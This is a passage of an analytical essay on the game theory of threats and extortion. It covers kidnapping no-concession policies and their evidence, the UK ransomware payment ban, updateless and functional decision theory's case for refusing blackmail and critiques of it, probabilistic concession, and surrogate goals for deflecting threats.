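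An accurate predictor can tell whether the other side's commitments are real. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make commitments the other side can verify, while the better predictor cannot.

Finally, the commitment must be in place before the threatener decides. Schelling notes that two people bargaining by letter may each sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, and then no deal is possible. If the mayor and the boss both bind themselves like this, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1.

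### How sure the threatener has to be

As before, a threat pays only when the target's chance of giving in is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Let *c* be the threatener's confidence that the commitment will hold, so that the chance of the target giving in is 1 − *c*. The threat stops paying when

*c* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Threatener | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Confidence needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
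| Alice, if Bob will press his own button in return | $1,000 | $2,500 | 28.6% |
| Alice | $1,000 | $500 | 66.7% |
| Crime boss | 20 | 1 | 95.2% |
| Crime boss, if a failed threat costs only 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 99.5% |

The threatener breaks even at these levels. They differ because of what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, which is all it stands to lose. If Alice is two-thirds sure that Bob will refuse, her expected gain is a third of $1,000 and her expected loss is two-thirds of $500, both about $333. A crime boss who is equally sure that the mayor will refuse expects to gain 6.7 and lose 0.7, so the threat is still well worth making.

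Doubts about a commitment also add up. Suppose the mayor would certainly give in without one. The boss must then believe both that the mayor has made the commitment and that it will hold. If the boss is 97% sure of each, and the two are independent, the combined confidence is 94.1%, which is slightly too low. Alice needs to be only about 82% sure of each.

If Bob's commitment relies on a penalty for giving in, a larger threat requires a larger penalty. When Alice can destroy $10,000, a forfeit of just over $9,000 makes refusing worthwhile. If she could destroy $50,000, he would need a forfeit of more than $49,000. A threatener can therefore overcome this kind of commitment by threatening something worse, but that does not work against a target that is unable to pay.

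### What happens when governments refuse to pay kidnappers

The United States adopted its policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers in March 1973, after members of the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers killed both men hours later. According to Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, the American position was originally meant to keep host governments responsible for protecting diplomats, and deterrence became the main justification later.

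The strongest evidence that refusal deters comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They used a statistical model to estimate the underlying rate of kidnapping from 1978 to 2013 and the dates at which it changed. They compared the United States and Britain with two overlapping groups: the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

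Jenkins gives the share of kidnappings that won concessions. The last column below, calculated from the threat formula for the later period, shows how many times larger the gain from success must be than the loss from failure for a kidnapping to be worthwhile.

| Nationality of hostages | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 | Gain needed, as a multiple of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% | 8.3 |
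| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% | 8.6 |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% | 3.7 |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% | 3.2 |

Even the countries that refuse fall somewhat short of perfect refusal, partly because other governments sometimes made concessions for American hostages. Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler as saying that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one more being taken.

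By contrast, Jenkins reports that RAND, the research organisation where he works, found little connection in the 1970s between governments' policies and later kidnappings. A database covering 1970 to 2016 records 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, come first. This may only reflect how many Americans and Britons live and travel abroad, and how much kidnappers dislike their governments' foreign policies.

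Two later studies that Jenkins reviews also found little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded in *Held Hostage* (2015) that jihadist groups mostly seize whoever is available. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

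These findings may be partly compatible. If kidnappers can't tell hostages apart beforehand, one country's refusal only slightly lowers the average chance of payment and gives its citizens no special protection, while every payment makes kidnapping in general more attractive. This does not explain why Brandt and colleagues found that concessions by a group of countries raised the kidnapping rate for those countries' citizens. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it.

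### Why refusal may fail to deter

Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and they probably did not understand the policy.

Those who understood the government's commitment not to give in had reasons to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to secure the release of Americans held in Lebanon. Kidnappers released individual hostages as the arms were delivered, but they also seized more people. American families and companies could also pay ransoms, so a criminal who only wanted cash had little reason to care what the government would do.

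Some kidnappers benefit even when nobody pays, because they gain publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. *L* in the formula is then zero or negative, so the threatener has no reason to stop even if he is certain the target will refuse. This is probably why terrorists continue to take Americans hostage. According to Horner, the United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, though Sandler believes that paying ransoms would have made the number much higher.

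Refusing to make concessions can prevent many threats and still lead to more hostage deaths, because hostages may be killed when refusal fails to deter. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of other Western hostages. Suppose refusal leads to 100 kidnappings and concessions lead to 187, the top of the range that Brandt and colleagues found. At those death rates, 47 hostages die under refusal and about 22 under concessions. This comparison exaggerates the harm of refusing, because hostility to the United States probably explains some of the killings. It also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill using ransom money.

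### Making payment illegal

A government can try to strengthen a commitment by preventing other people from paying. In 1991, Italy passed a law that froze the assets of a kidnapped person's close family. If such a law works, the family cannot pay, and kidnappers can learn this from the law. But relatives may borrow money or hide the kidnapping from the police. Jenkins says that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransoms for a time "with little apparent effect", and warns that such laws may simply lead people to negotiate in secret.

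When one target refuses to give in, threateners can also turn to another. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, urban guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings continued until the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups through brutal repression. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions.

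Britain plans a partial ban on payments to criminals who use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*, the ban would extend an existing one on payments by government departments. The UK government said the ban would cover public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including hospitals, councils and schools, and would make them less attractive targets. Nearly three quarters of consultation respondents supported it.

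Other businesses could still pay, but would have to notify the government first. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Home Office confirmed these plans in its 2025 response to the consultation. In February 2026, Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* still described the ban as a proposal, so the ban could not yet provide evidence about deterrence. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* raises the possibility that criminals will turn to private companies outside the ban, much as Argentina's kidnappers turned to executives.

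### From kidnappers to acausal threateners

A kidnapper and an acausal threatener make the same basic calculation. An acausal threatener could also switch its target from an agent that refuses to give in to one that would, if both can provide what it wants.

A government may refuse to pay a ransom for one hostage because later kidnappers will hear about it. The target of an acausal threat may face a single decision that no other threatener ever observes, so it cannot build a reputation for refusing. Threateners have to be able to predict its refusal from the way it makes decisions. Many threateners might model the same target, which is roughly equivalent to facing repeated threats. If the target's policy is to give in, all of them can discover this without seeing it give in to anyone.

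A government can promise never to pay extortioners, then make a secret deal and hope to keep its reputation. The target of an acausal threat can't bluff this way, because an accurate predictor would foresee the deal and treat the target as one that pays. But a target that would really refuse doesn't need to announce this.

The figures for kidnapping do not carry over to acausal threats either. Ransoms pay for further kidnappings, which may account for some of the increase that Brandt and colleagues found, but an acausal concession need not fund another threat. Also, no one can arrest a threatener they cannot contact.

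Timing is also more of a problem with distant threateners. A pledge the mayor makes today can influence a boss who decides tomorrow, but not a distant threatener that has already modelled the mayor, unless that threatener also predicted the pledge. A CDT agent sees no benefit in pledging to influence a prediction that has already been made, so it remains exposed to such threateners. An agent that would refuse without a pledge does not have this weakness.

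## The case for refusing without a prior commitment

An updateless agent can refuse without a prior commitment because it follows the policy that looked best before the threat arrived. Critics object that the agent accepts ruin to avoid a situation it is already in.

### Comparing policies from before the threat

Suppose the mayor has just received a letter from the crime boss. A CDT mayor takes the letter as given and compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100. An updateless mayor reasons from the beliefs held before the letter arrived.

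1. The available policies are to give in if threatened and to refuse if threatened.
2. Each policy attracts a certain number of threats. A boss who predicts well will threaten a mayor who would give in, and leave alone a mayor who would refuse.
3. The cost of a policy is the number of threats it attracts multiplied by the loss from each. Giving in attracts one threat and costs 10. Refusing attracts none and costs nothing.
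4. Refusing is the cheaper policy, so the mayor refuses, even though the letter is already on the desk.

The updateless mayor has read the letter and believes it. A policy can prescribe different responses to different letters, so the mayor can still react to what this one says. But when comparing policies, the mayor still counts the cases in which no letter came, weighted by how probable they were beforehand, so refusing gets credit for the threats it prevents.

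If refusing prevents only some threats, whether the mayor should refuse depends on how many it prevents. A refused threat costs ten times as much as one the mayor gives in to, so refusing is better only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. For example, if giving in would attract twenty threats, the mayor should refuse only if refusing would attract fewer than two.

### Mechanical blackmail

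Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to a case called mechanical blackmail, which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter announcing that the program is running.

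A CDT agent pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen, also pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail either agent. Before the letter came, either agent would have paid to bind itself to refuse.

An FDT agent imagines two worlds. In one, its decision procedure pays on receiving the letter, so the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. In the other, its decision procedure refuses. The agent would then lose $1,000,000 if the blackmailer ran the program, but she almost certainly doesn't. The agent prefers the second world, so it refuses. Because the blackmailer predicts this perfectly, she never sends the letter.

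Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent here as choosing an act, although they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as UDT does. They say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents and does not affect their examples.

Another example is a letter that exploits EDT agents but not CDT agents. The agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and sends a letter only in two cases: if there are no termites and the agent will respond by paying $1,000, or if there are termites and the agent will not pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, since paying does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying costs $900 on average and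 prevents no damage. Under a policy of refusing, the letter arrives only when there are termites, but they would have been there anyway.

### How accurate the threatener has to be

Suppose the crime boss threatens only when he predicts that the mayor will give in, and his prediction is right with probability *a*, whichever policy the mayor has. A mayor who would give in receives a threat with probability *a* and loses 10*a* on average. A mayor who would refuse receives one only when the boss is wrong, and loses 100(1 − *a*) on average. Refusing is better when

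100(1 − *a*) < 10*a*, that is, when *a* > 10/11, or about 91%.

If the boss is right 95% of the time, the expected loss is 9.5 from giving in and 5 from refusing, so an updateless mayor would refuse. If he is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 8 from giving in and 20 from refusing, so an updateless mayor would give in.

More generally, if giving in costs *C* and the penalty costs *D*, refusing is better when *a* > *D*/(*C* + *D*).

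| Cost of giving in | Cost of the penalty | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 50.3% |
| 10 (the mayor) | 100 | 90.9% |
| $1,000 (mechanical blackmail) | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 99.999% |

Unlike the threatener's threshold, *L*/(*G* + *L*), the updateless target's threshold depends on how severe the penalty is. Against a boss who is right 95% of the time, the mayor should refuse if the penalty is 100 but give in if it is 1,000. Threateners therefore have a reason to demand little and threaten a severe penalty. An updateless mayor would have to count any extra threats of this kind as a disadvantage of giving in to them.

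Yudkowsky and Soares assume a different kind of error. Their blackmailer always recognises agents who would pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser would pay. Paying then costs $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average. The FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If she were wrong more than 0.1% of the time, it would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, but this is probably a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

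With this kind of error, the mayor should refuse as long as the boss wrongly threatens fewer than 10% of refusers. The earlier calculation gave a slightly lower limit of about 9% because that boss also overlooked some mayors who would have given in, which reduced the expected loss from giving in.

### Responding to offers but not to threats

An agent could resist mechanical blackmail by never handing over money, but that policy would be disastrous in another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, which they take from Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the agent can withdraw only on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

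If the driver's accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest passengers, a policy of paying loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. Not paying loses an average of $990,000, because the driver usually leaves the agent behind. An FDT agent therefore pays when it reaches the city. A CDT agent would keep the money once it was safe, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it to die. The FDT agent thus pays the driver but not the blackmailer, while the CDT agent pays the blackmailer and would cheat the driver.

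Yudkowsky draws a general rule from cases like these, in remarks quoted in the May 2025 LessWrong post *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*. An agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that leave both sides better off, but not from being able to respond to threats. He compares agents to a rock, a player that makes the same move whatever anyone else does. Behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent should never do worse than one, unless it meets someone who will accept a loss to punish the way it makes decisions.

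Yudkowsky's example adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. One player could threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect in return. This might work on a naive opponent, but there is no reason to try it on a rock that always defects, so an agent that would give in does worse than the rock. However, the rock can never agree to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as two agents could if they can read each other's code or have a record of keeping their word. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to make such deals but should respond to the threat as a rock would.

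The post objects that a threatener might occasionally nuke a rock to show its other targets that turning into a rock won't save them. The crime boss could have the same motive. He loses 1 by punishing a refuser and gains 20 if another mayor gives in, so the punishment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of one more success by over 5 percentage points. He may therefore punish refusers even though he is not hostile to any particular decision theory. Yudkowsky's rule also depends on the threatener being accurate. If the boss is right only 80% of the time, a mayor who can respond to threats loses 8 on average, compared with 20 for a mayor who behaves like a rock.

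### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald exposed her as a blackmailer, his own secret would come out too, and both would suffer. Paying is better for him, and because Stormy knows this, she has a reason to blackmail him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually think that being irrational would be an advantage here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that exposing her would be the rational choice.

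Schwarz considers this view insane and makes the stakes more lopsided to show why. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even an FDT agent could end up in this position. You are certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid being blackmailed, even if a person who refuses would probably not have received it.

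Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove this from premises both sides accept. He also accepts that purely selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime than purely selfish CDT agents, because blackmailers would approach them less often. But among agents already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do much better. Schwarz prefers to test a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test.

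He also argues that one can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin them both than submit to Stormy, refusing would be his best option even according to CDT, and she would know it. In the mayor's case, the mayor would have to value bringing down the boss at more than 90. Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by giving it CDT and suitable feelings about other people.

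A commenter on the post replies that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. Pride is also less flexible than a calculation. If the boss predicts correctly only 80% of the time, a proud mayor still refuses and loses 20 on average, leaving aside the satisfaction of revenge. An updateless mayor would give in and lose 8. But in a world where most threateners predict well, pride may work nearly as well as FDT and be much easier to build.

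### How defenders of refusal answer

If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, FDT agents never receive threats. One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that this makes the cases where FDT agents do badly impossible, so they should not count against the theory. Schwarz answers that he meant the blackmailer to be fallible, so a few FDT agents will face ruin.

Another commenter accepts this but points out that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. How small depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz replies, correctly, that such a blackmailer is still possible. If the error rate is one in a million, refusing is the better policy, because it costs ten cents on average and a policy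 of paying costs $1. A million refusers together save about $1,000,000, but one of them loses $100,000 and could have avoided that loss by paying $1.

A third reply is that you may be wrong about which person you are. To predict what you would do, the blackmailer has to consider a hypothetical version of you that has received the threat. If you decide to refuse, you are probably that version, and your refusal keeps the real you safe. Schwarz objects that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The reply is stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, because a simulated target might be unable to tell that it was simulated. It is weak if the blackmailer is a crime boss relying on a hunch about the mayor's character.

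Yudkowsky and Soares argue that refusing is rational even without a prior commitment. If it is rational to commit to an act beforehand, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. Commitments take foresight and can use up resources, so an agent that can do without them is better off. The two also argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas a CDT agent would, given the chance, rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. Some defenders of CDT accept this result and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

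Gauthier made a similar argument about the threat-ignorer on the desert island, and Schwarz complains that the FDT paper does not mention Gauthier's theory. Parfit replied to Gauthier that an act is not rational just because it comes from a useful disposition, and that reply applies here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory of rationality should be judged by how well its followers do in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks FDT does better only if "fair" is defined to suit it. A defender of CDT could call mechanical blackmail unfair, because the outcome also depends on a prediction that the agent can no longer affect.

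### Paying for the past

The reasoning that leads an FDT agent to refuse threats can also lead it to give money away. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a commenter, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, then asks for $9 back on Friday. She has no way of taking it, but she convinces him that before paying him, she had figured out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and that she would have given him only $10 if this hadn't amused her so much.

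If Fred follows FDT, he compares a world in which he returns the $9 and ends up with $11 with one in which he keeps it and ends up with $10. He therefore returns the money, although he could walk away with $20. This earns him an extra dollar if Alice's story is true and loses him $9 if she made it up. If he thinks the story is true with probability *s*, keeping the money leaves him with an average of 10*s* + 20(1 − *s*) dollars, while returning it leaves him with $11, so he should return it only if *s* is above 90%. An updateless agent therefore has to be careful about whom it believes, because anyone who could persuade it that a past favour depended on its present generosity could take its money without threatening it.

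### Supposing that a decision procedure had a different output

Schwarz also objects that FDT is not precise enough to apply. An FDT agent has to suppose that its decision procedure, a mathematical function, gave a different output, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so one could derive both that the blackmailer would send the letter and that she wouldn't.

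Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be a contradiction. People can also think about how others would have treated them if they were known to behave differently.

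*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the theory more precise by describing CDT, EDT and FDT as three operations on a causal diagram of a decision problem. This shows what an FDT agent calculates once it has a diagram, but the agent still has to know which parts of the world depend on its decision procedure. The description of mechanical blackmail includes this information, namely that the blackmailer acts on an accurate prediction. The target of an acausal threat would have to work it out for itself, and if it got this wrong, it could refuse a threatener that was never going to be deterred.

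The definition of FDT does not imply that an agent should refuse every threat. An FDT agent chooses whichever output leads to the best outcome. In mechanical blackmail, the best output is refusal, because the blackmailer runs her program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she ran it on everyone regardless, refusing would cost the agent $1,000,000 and would not prevent the blackmail, so an FDT agent would pay. A rule of never giving in therefore needs a further argument about what threateners are like.

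### Schmied's commitment theory

The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, by Schmied, tries to keep the advice to refuse without claiming that refusing is rational at the time. Schmied starts with a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat has a small downside for him, and he does it only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing. Since other situations are like this, Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

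People who make Schmied's commitment behave like FDT agents, but they can agree with Schwarz that paying would be the rational choice once the threat has arrived. They refuse out of something like loyalty to their past selves. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about how we should make our future selves act irrationally. The commitment is close to Parfit's "rational irrationality", but it covers situations nobody has thought of yet, without a separate drug or contract for each.

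Schmied tests the idea on a version of the philosopher Will MacAskill's "Bomb" problem. The last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A now-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected the person to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The person can see a bomb in the left-hand box.

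Before seeing the boxes, the person would have had to choose between almost certainly spending hours cleaning and a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Someone who prefers the tiny risk should commit to the left-hand box. Having committed, the person must now take that box, even though it contains the bomb. Schmied thinks it is an open empirical question whether anyone could go through with this, and a threatener who doubted it would not be deterred.

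Like any pledge, the great commitment comes too late to affect a prediction that a threatener has already made. Schmied thinks humans can mostly ignore this problem, since nobody has modelled them closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. This is plausible when the threatener is a crime boss or a kidnapper. But an acausal threatener would need a detailed model of its target, so a target with reason to worry about one cannot simply assume that no such model existed before it made the commitment.

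Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, objected in the comments to giving up the word "rational" to make the theory easier to accept. He would prefer an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational, and he thought it too early to stop looking for one. He also said he had little idea what such decision theories concretely recommend. Schmied does not prefer the new framing either, and offers it mainly so that the two sides can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why.

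### Deciding in advance what to react to

Updateless agents are supposed to be able to learn about threats safely. In 2024, Yudkowsky defended this view in the comments on a LessWrong post by the researcher Martín Soto, who had sometimes described updateless agents as if they were scared of information. Yudkowsky said that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish it for learning. When an updateless agent learns something, it reacts as its past self would have wanted. If its past self would have wanted it to refuse, reading the threat does it no harm.

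Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said his description was partly a caricature. But the agent must still decide in advance which of its future acts may depend on which information. Letting its acts depend on more information helps it respond better to some situations, but also gives other agents more ways to exploit it. Soto holds that the best amount of dependence varies with the agent's beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

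The mayor faces this choice when deciding whether to make an exception for unresponsive bosses. Suppose 5% of bosses carry out their threats whatever the mayor's policy is, and the rest threaten only when they correctly expect the mayor to give in. If the mayor never gives in, the average loss per boss is 0.05 × 100, or 5. If the mayor gives in only to bosses who prove that they are unresponsive, and nobody can fake the proof, the average loss falls to 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. But if a fraction *f* of the other bosses learn to fake it, the average loss is 0.5 + 9.5*f*, which is more than 5 once *f* is above about 47%. The mayor can safely read every proof, but has to estimate *f* before deciding whether to act on them.

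One commenter proposed a simpler rule, under which an agent would be updateless about what it observes but would always act on the results of its own calculations. Thinking clearly would then never harm the agent. Soto doubted both that observation and calculation can be sharply separated and that other agents would give up the chance to exploit what an agent works out. The rule might protect the mayor, who learns of the threat from a letter, but it could fail against an acausal threat, which the target discovers by calculation.

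## The case for conceding sometimes or redirecting the threat

If the boss makes the threat anyway, the mayor loses 100 by refusing instead of 10 by giving in, so some writers look for a policy that removes the reward for threatening with a smaller loss to the target. One proposal is to give in sometimes, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile. Another is to stay as willing to give in as before, but give the threatener something harmless to threaten.

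### Giving in just rarely enough

The first proposal comes from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn it by playing the ultimatum game. In the game, one player suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

Suppose a proposer offers a split of $10 to a responder who thinks $5 each is fair. If the responder accepts any offer, the proposer will offer very little. Rejecting every offer below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but it leaves the responder with nothing when a proposer offers $4, even one who sincerely has a different idea of fairness.

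The responder can do better by accepting the $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the proposer averages just under $5 (6 × 5/6) and would have done slightly better by offering $5. The responder still gets $4 about 83% of the time, for an average of about $3.33. If the offer is only $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9.

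The same rule can be applied to threats. As before, *G* is what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and *L* is what it loses if the target refuses. Let *F* be what the threatener would get from a fair outcome. The target gives in with a probability *p* that leaves the threatener with less than *F*:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* < *F*, that is, *p* < (*F* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*).

In the game of Chicken, suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. The drivers could decide fairly who swerves by tossing a coin, which gives each an average of 2. If one driver has instead committed to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97%. At 97%, the committed driver averages 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver loses 3.97 on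 average, compared with 100 for one who never swerves.

The mayor's case is different because the mayor and the boss have nothing to divide. If the boss had left the mayor alone, both would have had 0, so the boss's fair gain is 0. The limit is then *L*/(*G* + *L*), the same threshold we used earlier to determine whether a threat is worth making.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | *F* | Target may give in with a probability below |
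|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | $6 | $0 | $5 | 83.3% |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Alice and her button | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | 33.3% |
| Crime boss | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4.8% |

A mayor who stays just under this limit, by giving in 4.7% of the time, loses 95.8 on average when threatened, compared with 100 for one who always refuses. So in pure extortion this strategy is almost the same as refusal, at least when the threatener has much to gain and little to lose. Bob benefits more, because Alice loses half as much from a failed threat as she would gain from a successful one. He reduces his average loss from $10,000 to $7,030 by giving in 33% of the time.

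The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs. If the boss would really gain 40, the limit falls to 1/41, or 2.4%, and a mayor who gives in 4.7% of the time is worth threatening again. On this approach, a target that knows nothing about those payoffs should never give in.

A proposer who can make a second offer can exploit the strategy. A proposer who opens with $1, which the responder accepts about 5/9 of the time, and offers $5 if the responder rejects it will average about $7.22. The responder could prevent this by refusing any later offer, but would then lose good deals when the proposer had an honest reason for improving the terms. The strategy also needs a way to tell a committed threatener from a falling boulder, and it does not deter a threatener that committed itself while expecting a different policy.

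### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

The second proposal is to redirect threats rather than deter them. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the worst risks from advanced AI, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while working at the Center. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

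A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares more about survival, which makes it vulnerable to death threats. The agent changes its values so that it also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. A threatener can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses and the threatener follows through, the agent survives.

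Bob could use the same trick against Alice and her button.

1. Bob puts an AI agent in charge of his money. When Alice threatens to press her button, the agent pays her $1,000 half the time.
2. Bob looks for something that would cost Alice $500, like pressing the button, but would do him no harm. Suppose making the sphere fits.
3. He builds the agent to care about the sphere as much as about his savings, so that it pays half the time when Alice threatens to make one.
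4. Alice verifies this. Threatening to make the sphere now works as well for her as threatening to press the button, and Bob can make it work very slightly better so that she prefers it.
5. If the agent pays, Bob loses $1,000. If it refuses, Alice makes a sphere and Bob loses nothing.

| Alice threatens | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| To press the button | $250 | $5,500 |
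| To make the sphere | $250 | $500 |

Alice does as well as before, and Bob is $5,000 better off on average. But he still loses money to extortion, which he would avoid if refusing deterred Alice. If he always refused and had no surrogate goal, he would lose $10,000 whenever she threatened him anyway, so refusal is better only if it keeps the chance of a threat below 5%.

### Choosing a surrogate goal

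A surrogate goal should not affect the agent's ordinary behaviour. Platinum spheres of the right size hardly ever occur, so the agent can normally ignore them. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which the agent cares about the sphere only if someone creates the sphere to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trades, which he thinks is quite difficult.

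The surrogate also has to be separate from what the agent originally valued. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate, since a death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, a threatener might add a death threat to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests the agent care more about larger spheres, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere instead.

The cost to the threatener matters too. If the sphere cost Alice only $100, her average gain would rise to $450 and she would have more reason to threaten Bob. If it cost $900, her gain would fall to $50 and she would go back to the button. Baumann wants the change to be as close to neutral for the threatener as possible, but this is hard to arrange because the price of platinum may vary over time and between threateners.

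Surrogate goals may fail to redirect a threat when several people care about what was originally threatened. Suppose an agent's relatives also want it to survive, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threatener may still prefer to threaten the agent's death, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere affects only the one whose surrogate goal is to prevent spheres.

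Baumann wants neutrality partly because he worries that refusal could provoke punishment. A commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they may harm what the target really values to discourage others from making the same commitment. He does not regard this as a decisive argument against refusal, but he suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and considering refusal afterwards, so that any punishment is directed at the surrogate.

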